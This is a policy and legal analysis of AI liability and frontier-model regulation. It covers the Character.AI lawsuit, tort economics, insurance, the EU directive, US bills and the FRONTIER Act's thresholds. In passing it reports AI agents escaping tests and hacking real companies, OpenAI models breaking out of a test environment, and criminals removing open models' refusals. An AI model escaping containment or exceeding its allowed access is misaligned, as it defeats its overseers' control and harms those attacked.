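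The defendants argued that the app was a service, and that its chatbots' words were ideas, which courts generally don't treat as products. Garcia complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway distinguished the app's words from its design, and ruled that the app was a product for claims about design defects like these. She also held that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

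The defendants also claimed that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory.

Conway kept Google in the case although it neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that the founders had built the underlying technology while working at Google, and that Google later supplied the chips Character Technologies needed. Conway found these allegations enough, for now, to support claims that Google made a component of the app and could have knowingly helped Character Technologies. She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for an Islamic State attack. She reasoned that Google had tailored its services to one customer, while the social networks were open to everyone.

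In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The terms are secret, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement includes Google and both founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and an order from one district court doesn't bind others.

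### A catastrophe with a small developer's model

Suppose a company with 20 employees publishes the weights of a strong coding model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. A criminal gang removes the model's refusals, uses it to write an exploit and shuts down hospital networks in several states. Patients die, and the damage comes to $10 billion. The company had no duties under the state laws. The victims could still sue the company, but each step of the lawsuit would be harder than it was for Garcia.

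**Duty.** Character Technologies ran its own service and could have changed it at any time, but a developer that has published a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, no longer controls the copies. The victims would answer that the developer controlled the decision to publish and could foresee the danger because its own tests showed that the model was strong at hacking. A developer that had run no tests could say it didn't know, though a court might find its failure to test careless.

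**Defect.** Conway's distinction between design and ideas would help the developer if the gang had only asked for written instructions, which resemble the contents of a book. The distinction would help less if the model itself had broken into the networks, because then it worked as a tool. The victims would usually also have to show that a safer design was practical. They could point out that Moonshot left cyberattack material out of its training data, but the developer could reply that defenders need the same skills to find flaws in their own software.

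Courts often hold that a manufacturer is not the legal cause of harm when someone uses its product to commit a deliberate crime. The owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing, and victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued another. Both argued that the manufacturers should have made their products harder to turn into explosives. Federal appeals courts rejected the claims in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) and *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998).

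The chain of causation doesn't break if the crime is the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. That exception may apply more readily to AI than to fertiliser, since developers and governments have warned for years that criminals will use models for hacking. The victims would still have to show that the attack wouldn't have happened without the developer's model. If a rival's free model could have written the same exploit, the developer has a strong defence.

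The victims may be unable to prove which model the gang used. A model on the gang's own server leaves no records with its developer, so unless the police seize the server, the victims may have only the exploit, which many models could have written. The gang may also have used a version that someone else had trained further. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. But the pills were essentially identical, whereas AI models differ a great deal, and a free model has no sales from which to calculate a share.

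### Why a small company can ignore a large loss

Even a victim who proves everything can collect only what the company has. Suppose the company is worth $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $10 billion loss. Its own expected loss is:

(1 / 1,000) × $50 million = $50,000

Society's expected loss is:

(1 / 1,000) × $10 billion = $10 million

Now suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and removes 90% of the risk. It saves society $9 million in expected losses but the company only $45,000, so a company that considered only its own money wouldn't buy it. Google would, because it could pay the full $10 billion and so would save $9 million. Lawyers call a defendant with too little money to pay "judgment-proof". Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent for the small developers that the state laws also leave out.

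Making the case easier to prove would help little. If victims won one lawsuit in four, the company's expected loss would be $12,500. Strict liability might raise that to the full $50,000, which is still only half a per cent of the harm.

Plaintiffs usually cannot collect from the founders personally either, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Courts make an exception when owners have used a company for fraud or another improper purpose. Garcia argued that Shazeer and De Freitas had formed their company to get around Google's safety rules, and Conway allowed her to look for evidence before deciding whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over them. The case settled before any final decision.

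These calculations leave out conscience, reputation and prison, all of which influence real founders. They also assume that money could repair the loss. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the observation that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody, not even Google, could compensate the victims.

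### Punitive damages before the catastrophe

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay in advance for the risk of disasters that could not be compensated afterward. If a model caused a modest accident that could have been much worse, the court would add a sum on top of compensation to reflect the larger risk the developer took.

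Here is a simplified version. A release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. It also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident for which a court could make the developer pay. The expected cost of the catastrophe is:

(1 / 100,000) × $1 trillion = $10 million

To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller case, the court would award punitive damages of:

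$10 million / (1 / 10) = $100 million

A rich developer would then expect to pay $10 million, the same as the expected harm. A $50 million company couldn't pay the whole award, but it would face a 1 in 10 chance of bankruptcy, an expected loss of $5 million, compared with $500 from the catastrophe alone. Punitive damages therefore also change the incentives of small developers, although they don't remove the limit on what such companies can pay.

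Weil concedes that under his proposal, companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. In a comment on his LessWrong post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says the formula should therefore give heavy weight to how strongly the two risks are correlated. Punitive damages would be small or zero for a fake invoice written by a chatbot, but large for an agent that escaped its developer's control and deleted one company's files.

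Courts would also have to estimate probabilities that nobody knows. If the jury in the example put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million, the award would fall from $100 million to $10 million. Weil says that existing law also greatly limits punitive damages, which usually require malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $2 million of damage, an award of $100 million would be 50 times the compensation.

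### Compulsory insurance

Requiring insurance would address a company's lack of money more directly. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes a framework that combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A start-up would have to insure a dangerous model before release, but not a harmless one.

In the $10 billion example, the premium would be at least $10 million, a fifth of the company's value. If the $1 million safeguard cuts the risk by 90%, the premium falls to about $1 million, so installing it saves the company about $9 million in premiums. The insurer also has a reason to test the model before agreeing to cover its accidents.

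Insurers would struggle to set that premium because they have no record of AI catastrophes. They might refuse to sell any policy, which would make the requirement amount to a ban. Under a US system dating from 1957, nuclear plant operators must carry private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, but Congress also capped the industry's total liability. A similar cap for AI would bring back the gap between private and social losses for the worst disasters.

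Somebody would also have to decide which models are dangerous enough to need an insurance policy, which raises the same problems of testing and timing as the EU's designation power. Officials would have to find developers that ignored the requirement. A foreign developer could publish its weights without insurance, although American repositories and cloud companies could ask for proof of coverage.

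### Whether strict liability would end open research

A group such as the Arc Institute earns nothing from a free model, so it can't pass an insurance premium on to users. It also can't promise an insurer that it will monitor how people use the model. Strict liability with compulsory insurance might therefore stop universities and nonprofits from publishing strong models, while companies that sell access to closed models could raise their prices and keep operating.

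This objection is economically sound. Suppose a free model gives its users $50 million of benefits and carries $10 million of expected harm. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that had to pay for the harm and collected none of the benefits would keep the model private. Weil would reply that users of other products have to cover the damage those products cause, and that his insurance requirement grows with dangerous capabilities, so most research would need little or no insurance. This is persuasive for small models but much less so for models like Evo 2, whose most valuable uses are close to its dangerous ones. A government could keep the incentive and protect the research by paying part of the premium for nonprofit developers whose models pass safety tests.

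People who want fewer rules for developers don't necessarily want less liability. Ball, who drafted a model federal statute, complains that state rules on how developers train and release models especially burden start-ups and "open-source communities". But the statute preserves state authority over laws of general application, including the common law, which is made by judges and covers negligence.

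Scholars also disagree about how large a role liability should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks liability's key advantage is that it "directly addresses the core policy problem" of frontier AI. Weil has a good case for developers with plenty of money. For a small developer of open-weight models, liability can't be the main safeguard without insurance, and an insurance requirement is itself a kind of regulation.

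### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and has no compute or revenue threshold. EU countries must have it in national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Some will be late. Austria's government hadn't sent its bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

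The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm. This rule would help victims of the hospital attack if they could show that the model was defective.

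Manufacturers also remain responsible for faulty updates and for missing security updates while they control the software. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. A small agent company that has no duties under the state laws can therefore owe compensation in Europe.

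The directive excludes free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in it, according to the unofficial summary by Cyber Laws. What counts as commercial isn't always clear. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. Giving a product away in the course of business also counted under the original proposal, the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022).

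| Case | Would the developer probably be liable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Start-up sells access to a chatbot | Yes, if a defect injures someone |
| Start-up publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid service | Probably, though the law hasn't settled whether bare weights count as software |
| Nonprofit publishes a free model for researchers | Probably not |
| Company builds the nonprofit's model into a product it sells | The company would be, but not the nonprofit |
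| Laboratory uses a model only internally and it escapes | Probably not, because the laboratory hasn't put it on the market |

Even when the directive covers a product, it leaves out much of a catastrophe's cost. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, psychological harm and damage to private property or data. After the hospital attack, patients could sue, but the hospitals couldn't recover their repair bills. The directive doesn't require insurance, so victims still couldn't collect from a company without the money to pay. It also covers only products placed on the market after 9 December, so weights published earlier remain under the old rules, which didn't clearly cover software.

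The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to win by letting courts order disclosure and presume a causal link. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act in October 2026, and that the centre-right replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the new act to cover testing and development, which would include a model that escapes before release.

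### Bills in Congress

The American debate over AI liability intensified after AI agents escaped their tests and hacked real companies in the summer of 2026. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers agents acting on their own. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflict over who pays.

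Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to cover new technology, but that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). California's AB 316 bars developers, modifiers and users from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still argue that they took ordinary care, according to the unofficial site Humanoid Liability.

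The main federal proposals point in different directions:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin, September 2025) | Class AI systems as products; allow claims for negligent design, missing warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (October 2026) | Make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents |
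| Draft CLAIM Act (Trahan, October 2026) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers |
| RISE Act (Lummis, 2025) | Shield developers from many civil suits if they meet disclosure requirements |

The details of the Hawley–Murphy bill come from *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), and those of the CLAIM Act from *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). NBC News Clone, which condenses NBC's stories, describes the RISE Act. Unlike the state laws, that bill would protect a small developer from lawsuits if it published information about its model, which might be worth more to a start-up than avoiding a fine. But victims of a covered accident would lose a claim, even though the published documents might not mention the danger.

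The lawyer and blogger Bexis (2025) criticised the AI LEAD Act for drawing its findings from chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. Garcia's case settled without a decision on liability, so the objection still applied to it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026. One would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, but only on developers of the most powerful systems (Future of Life Institute, 2026). If lawmakers defined those systems by compute, the hospital victims' claim against a small developer would fall outside the bill. The other would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters it", according to the institute's summary. Criminals routinely strip refusals from open models, so a court could easily find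 that change foreseeable and hold the developer liable.

Most of these proposals make it easier to win a lawsuit, which doesn't help against a company with no money. One clause in the AI LEAD Act comes closer to addressing this. It would let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A company that builds its product on a model from a bankrupt or unreachable developer would lose that protection, so it would have a reason to check the developer's finances, ask for proof of insurance or test the model itself. The clause would not affect a gang that downloads the weights.

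## Two federal proposals that would move the thresholds

Two federal proposals, unlike the liability bills in Congress, would determine which developers have to guard against accidents, and both would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers mainly by what they spend on AI. The other proposal is a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October and reportedly has a compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

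### Spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill displacing state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support one. After a discussion draft in June, they introduced the bill on 23 July. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

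The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines foundation models and frontier models almost exactly as the states do. It replaces the $500 million revenue threshold with a spending threshold and a much lower revenue threshold. Both figures cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and are recalculated every month.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
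|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

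The spending total includes money that a company pays or owes for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether accountants treat it as a yearly expense or a long-term investment.

The yearly outside audit of a large developer checks whether it followed its own framework, which could be a weak one. The licensed organisation must judge whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

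Developers in the lowest tier would face stricter rules than under the state laws, which fine only large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general could seek up to $1 million from any frontier developer for each day of a violation. Developers would also have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. If the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July were frontier models, OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the escape under this rule.

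### Six developers under both laws

The table runs six invented developers through California's SB 53 and the federal bill. It assumes that their revenue is the same every year.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | AI spending over 36 months | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 10^27 | $20 billion | $40 billion | All duties, with fines | Very large |
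| Laboratory with nothing to sell | 2 × 10^26 | $2 million | $4.5 billion | Light duties, no fines | Lowest tier, with fines |
| Start-up with its first product | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $2 billion | Light duties, no fines | Large |
| Industrial group with one big model | 1.2 × 10^26 | $20 billion, almost none from AI | $600 million | All duties, with fines | Lowest tier, with fines |
| Profitable AI company | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion from AI | $1.5 billion | None | None |
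| Private university | 10^24 | $8 billion | $50 million | None | None |

A spending threshold covers companies like the start-up, which a revenue threshold would miss. Under the federal bill, the start-up would have to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. The monthly calculation also covers fast-growing companies sooner. A developer with no earlier sales that earned $25 million a month, Moonshot's approximate rate in June 2026, would pass $50 million in its third month. At that rate, it would never reach California's threshold of $500 million a year.

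The laboratory with nothing to sell stays in the lowest tier however much it spends, because the bill requires both the spending and the revenue for a higher tier. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, set out to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. It is private and doesn't publish accounts, so the table's figures are not its own. A company with that plan could spend billions on a powerful model and use it internally without ever having to write a safety framework. This is the clearest gap in the bill's tiers. Changing "both" to "either" in one definition would close it, but would also bring in companies with modest spending and $50 million in revenue, so dropping the revenue condition would be more precise.

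The spending threshold also creates a gap that SB 53 doesn't have. The industrial group is rich enough to pay for any safety measure, but AI is a sideline for it. At the price inferred earlier from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. Final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, so a company that trained one such model might spend in total:

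$100 million / 0.226 ≈ $440 million

$100 million / 0.096 ≈ $1.04 billion

Salaries would add to this, but many companies with one large model could still stay below $1 billion over three years. More will be able to as chips get cheaper.

The profitable AI company and the university fall outside both laws because their models are below the compute threshold. If a private university trained a model above 10^26 operations, perhaps with donated computing time, California would probably treat it as a large frontier developer, because its tuition and hospital income would count and the state has no academic exemption. The federal bill has no academic exemption either, but the university would be in the lowest tier because it wouldn't have spent $1 billion on AI. Donated computing time might not count as spending.

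The bill's definition of an affiliate may contain a drafting mistake. It describes control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A start-up could then argue that its rich owner's revenue and spending don't count. The states' laws cover both direct and indirect control.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The idea of basing AI rules on the developer's size goes further than the FRONTIER Act. In the debate over whether laws should regulate AI models or the ways people use them, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws about frontier AI should instead cover large AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper on 7 July 2025. Dean Ball wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House's science and technology office.

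New York's June 2025 bill already contained a spending test. On the same day as the Carnegie paper, Anthropic published its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which would have exempted smaller companies and used a combination of compute, cost, test results, revenue and research spending to identify frontier developers. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the suggested financial cut-offs as about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

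The case for covering companies is that a compute threshold applies to one model at a time, while many of the risks come from the developer as a whole. Weak security exposes every model the company holds, and an experimental model can escape before anyone decides whether to release it. Total spending also still identifies a frontier developer that moves compute away from its final training runs, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

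The main objection is that a small company can make a dangerous model, and a rule about company size ignores it by design. Even a pure spending threshold, with no compute threshold, might miss the developers of strong open models. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year, according to Denain and Wu. Three years at that rate comes to:

3 × $216 million = $648 million

Z.ai's spending has probably grown since, and salaries would add to it, but its models were already competing with those of companies that spent billions. Better methods therefore weaken a spending threshold much as they weaken a compute threshold.

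Spending is also harder to verify than revenue. A company that uses one data centre both to train models and to serve customers has to decide how much of the cost to count as training, and it can choose a split that keeps it below $1 billion. A company that rents its chips has less room to choose because it gets a bill.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of the company-based approach, because a developer must first train a model above 10^26 operations to be covered. As under the state laws, the developer's safety framework then has to cover only its frontier models, a category that might exclude GPT-5. A more thorough company-based law would cover every powerful model that such a developer trains or uses.

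The bill's supporters see its limited scope as an advantage. Cosponsor Scott Franklin says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to large research investments lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". A California Assembly committee gave a similar reason when it first added a revenue threshold to SB 53.

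### What the states could no longer require

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, submitting to outside audits, and reporting incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

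The preemption clause covers many more developers than the bill's duties do. The duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the clause defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model for internal use or use by others. It also refers to "an AI model", not to a frontier model. As written, it would stop California from requiring tests of models trained with 10^24 operations, and New York from bringing back its clause on distilled models. A state rule making developers of biology models such as Evo 2 report their tests for dangerous abilities would probably be preempted too, even though the bill puts no duties on those developers.

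States would keep some powers:

- They could enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include negligence and product liability.
- They could regulate the companies and people who use AI, so a rule for anyone giving an agent control of a water system would probably survive.
- They could protect children and set conditions for their own purchases of AI.
- Their attorneys general could receive developers' federal reports and sue over violations.

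The word "new" may cause a dispute, because a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligation. But the clause also forbids states to enforce such laws, and the sponsors' summary shows that they meant to cover existing laws.

Supporters argue that one national standard is simpler for developers and better for the public. Cosponsor Scott Peters prefers "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" to a patchwork of 50 state laws. The patchwork is small now because the three state laws are so alike, but a developer could reasonably worry about what the other 47 states will do. The stronger case for preemption is that the federal bill adds things the states lack, including fines for small frontier developers, licensed assessors and a power to stop a dangerous model. That argument applies only to developers above the threshold, so it gives no reason to stop states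 from regulating developers that the federal bill leaves alone.

### Anthropic's lower compute threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation with different thresholds. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to Quartz (2026), the company wanted independent evaluations to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

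Using "or" instead of "and" affects which developers in the table are covered. Anthropic's framework would cover the laboratory with nothing to sell, because it spends $1.5 billion a year. It would also cover the profitable AI company, because its model is above 10^25 operations. The start-up with its first product would no longer be covered, because it spends about $670 million a year and earns $100 million. The industrial group would not be covered either, because the revenue test counts only income from AI.

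The 10^25 threshold would cover some of the models that state laws miss. Cursor's Composer 2 probably passed it, and Cursor's revenue is probably high enough too. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably passed it as well, but Moonshot's revenue may still be too low. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would remain uncovered regardless of DeepSeek's revenue. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its framework, noting that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

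On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it put the framework's ideas into legislative language. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a threshold of 10^25 operations. Press accounts don't settle whether the draft also kept the framework's revenue and spending tests, and the first objection to the draft depends heavily on whether it did.

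### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that a 10^25-FLOPs threshold is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, and that well-funded laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

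If compute were the only test, Sacks would have a good point. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^25 costs about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. If chips became 30% cheaper per operation each year, the cost after three years would be:

$10 million × 0.7^3 ≈ $3.4 million

If compliance cost $3 million a year, it would nearly double the cost of one such run for a start-up but add only about 0.02% to the expenses of a laboratory that spends $13 billion a year. Sacks is also right that the rules could then help companies such as Anthropic against smaller competitors.

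The June framework's size tests remove most of the objection. A start-up would have to earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion in a year before the law applied, and few companies in Silicon Valley do either. Anthropic supported a similar exemption when it endorsed SB 53, saying that start-ups and smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. Sacks could still answer that legislators can drop a size test later, or that inflation and growth will gradually bring more companies above it.

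His comparison with leading models doesn't show that models at 10^25 are safe, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did well on Moonshot's hacking test with less than half that much compute.

### The power to stop a model

Safety advocates made almost the opposite complaint, that the draft would bind the largest developers too loosely. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's text would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

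Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of *not* blocking it.

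The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order that takes effect at once, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The order would lapse after at most 45 days unless the Secretary made a formal finding and issued a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could get a hearing within the department, and a court could review the final order afterwards. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

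The power applies to frontier developers of every size, including the laboratory with nothing to sell. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models, including distilled ones, trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It usually wouldn't bind a rival that had secretly harvested the model's outputs or a criminal who had downloaded its weights. The Secretary also couldn't use this power against a model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because it isn't a frontier model.

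A serious argument for Anthropic's approach is that an official who can halt a company's main product without first persuading a judge could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Hashim himself describes the draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". The federal bill offers some protection, since the Secretary must give written reasons, report to Congress and justify the order at the hearing. But 45 days without access to a court, except for a constitutional claim, is a long time for a company whose income depends on one model. A court order available within a day or two, with the judge weighing harms on both sides, would address much of the concern about abuse while leaving the government stronger than Anthropic's draft does.

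Critics also objected to the rules for outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft, which would let them certify themselves and would not require a license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The draft would also preempt state laws much as the FRONTIER Act would, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

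Cimino replied that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices, and that the text didn't include everything the company wanted in law. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the reply addressed particular concerns but not the bill's central problem or the decision to circulate the bill.

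Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a firmer position in an essay on 30 November. According to the summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), he wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test frontier models, and the government to be able to block training runs as well as releases. He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A bill that followed the essay would differ from the leaked draft on most of the points the draft's critics raised.

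### Keeping the thresholds current

California's yearly review can recommend a lower threshold as well as a higher one, but only the legislature can make the change.

The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower any of them. This limit fits poorly with the bill's own criteria, which require the Under Secretary to aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. Those improvements are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold.

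The effect could be large. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold after two years to keep pace with the largest training runs, which had been growing 4.6-fold a year:

10^26 × 4.6^2 ≈ 2.1 × 10^27

If better methods meanwhile cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, matching a 10^26 run from the start of the period would take:

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

The threshold would then be about 190 times the compute needed for an ability that the law had covered two years earlier. The bill does not require such an increase, and an Under Secretary could reasonably refuse to make one.

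A raise-only rule does protect small companies. A start-up planning a training run would know that no official could bring it under the law by regulation. The rule also leaves the decision to regulate more companies to elected legislators. It would be easier to defend if states could still act when Congress was slow, but combined with preemption, it leaves Congress as the only body that could extend these duties to smaller training runs.

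Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is even more rigid, because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Amodei's essay moves away from fixed numbers. To slow dangerous development, he had considered limiting the compute that companies use for research, but he now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency, which would block models that reached a dangerous ability without matching safeguards. That test would cover a capable model made cheaply only if the law applied it to every developer, without a compute or spending threshold as the first step.

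### The bills in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have moved beyond committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*), but no vote seems to have taken place by early December. Anthropic's draft was never a bill before Congress, and no revised version seems to be public.

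Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Democrats may be less willing to displace state laws, but President Trump, who has signed an order meant to curtail those laws, would still have to sign any bill. Unless the two sides agree, New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect on 1 January with the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds unchanged.
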